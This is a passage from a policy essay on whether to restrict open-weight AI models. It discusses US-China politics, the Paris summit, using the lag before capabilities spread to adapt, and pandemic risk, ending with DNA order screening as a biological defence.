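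Politics is probably a bigger obstacle. Amodei hopes for Chinese cooperation, but in the same post he calls the Chinese Communist Party the most capable authoritarian threat and asks the US to deny China chips. Chinese officials may see little reason to help a country that is trying to hold them back. Congress is working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Both governments thus treat open models partly as a way to win influence abroad, and neither wants to give that up first.

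Earlier diplomacy is not encouraging either. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Paris AI summit in February 2025 ended with a declaration that endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not address the most advanced models. The US and the UK were not among its 64 signatories. In July 2026, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. They were mainly worried about AI speeding up its own development, but the inspections such an effort would need could also help enforce an agreement on weights.

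### Using the delay to adapt

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's CSET, argued in 2025 that governments can't stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, because reproducing a capability becomes much cheaper once a leading company has shown it is possible. She thinks society should use the time before a capability becomes widely available to prepare for it.

Mishcon de Reya takes a similar view and compares AI with cryptography, where designers build systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows the algorithm. It argues that keeping weights closed may gain some time, but that states and other advanced actors will get what they want regardless. It accepts that restrictions make things harder for less capable attackers. This concession is significant because most rogue actors fall into that group.

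Adaptation can work well against hacking, at least for organisations that manage to fix their systems before open models catch up.

Pandemics are the hardest case for this approach. The industry letter's signatories believe broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei expects the opposite in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. If defenders need two years to prepare and the lag is six months, they will be eighteen months late.

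This argument supports lengthening the delay in biology, and it is compatible with Toner's advice to use whatever delay there is. An American rule alone would hardly lengthen the delay while Chinese companies publish models that are as good or better at biology. An agreement that included China could lengthen it, until someone leaked, stole or independently built a model with the same abilities.

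Some biological defences can also start sooner than a vaccine programme. Greenblatt recommends screening DNA orders, for example. This would hinder an attacker who needed to buy DNA, whichever model had helped plan the attack, but not one who could make it themselves.
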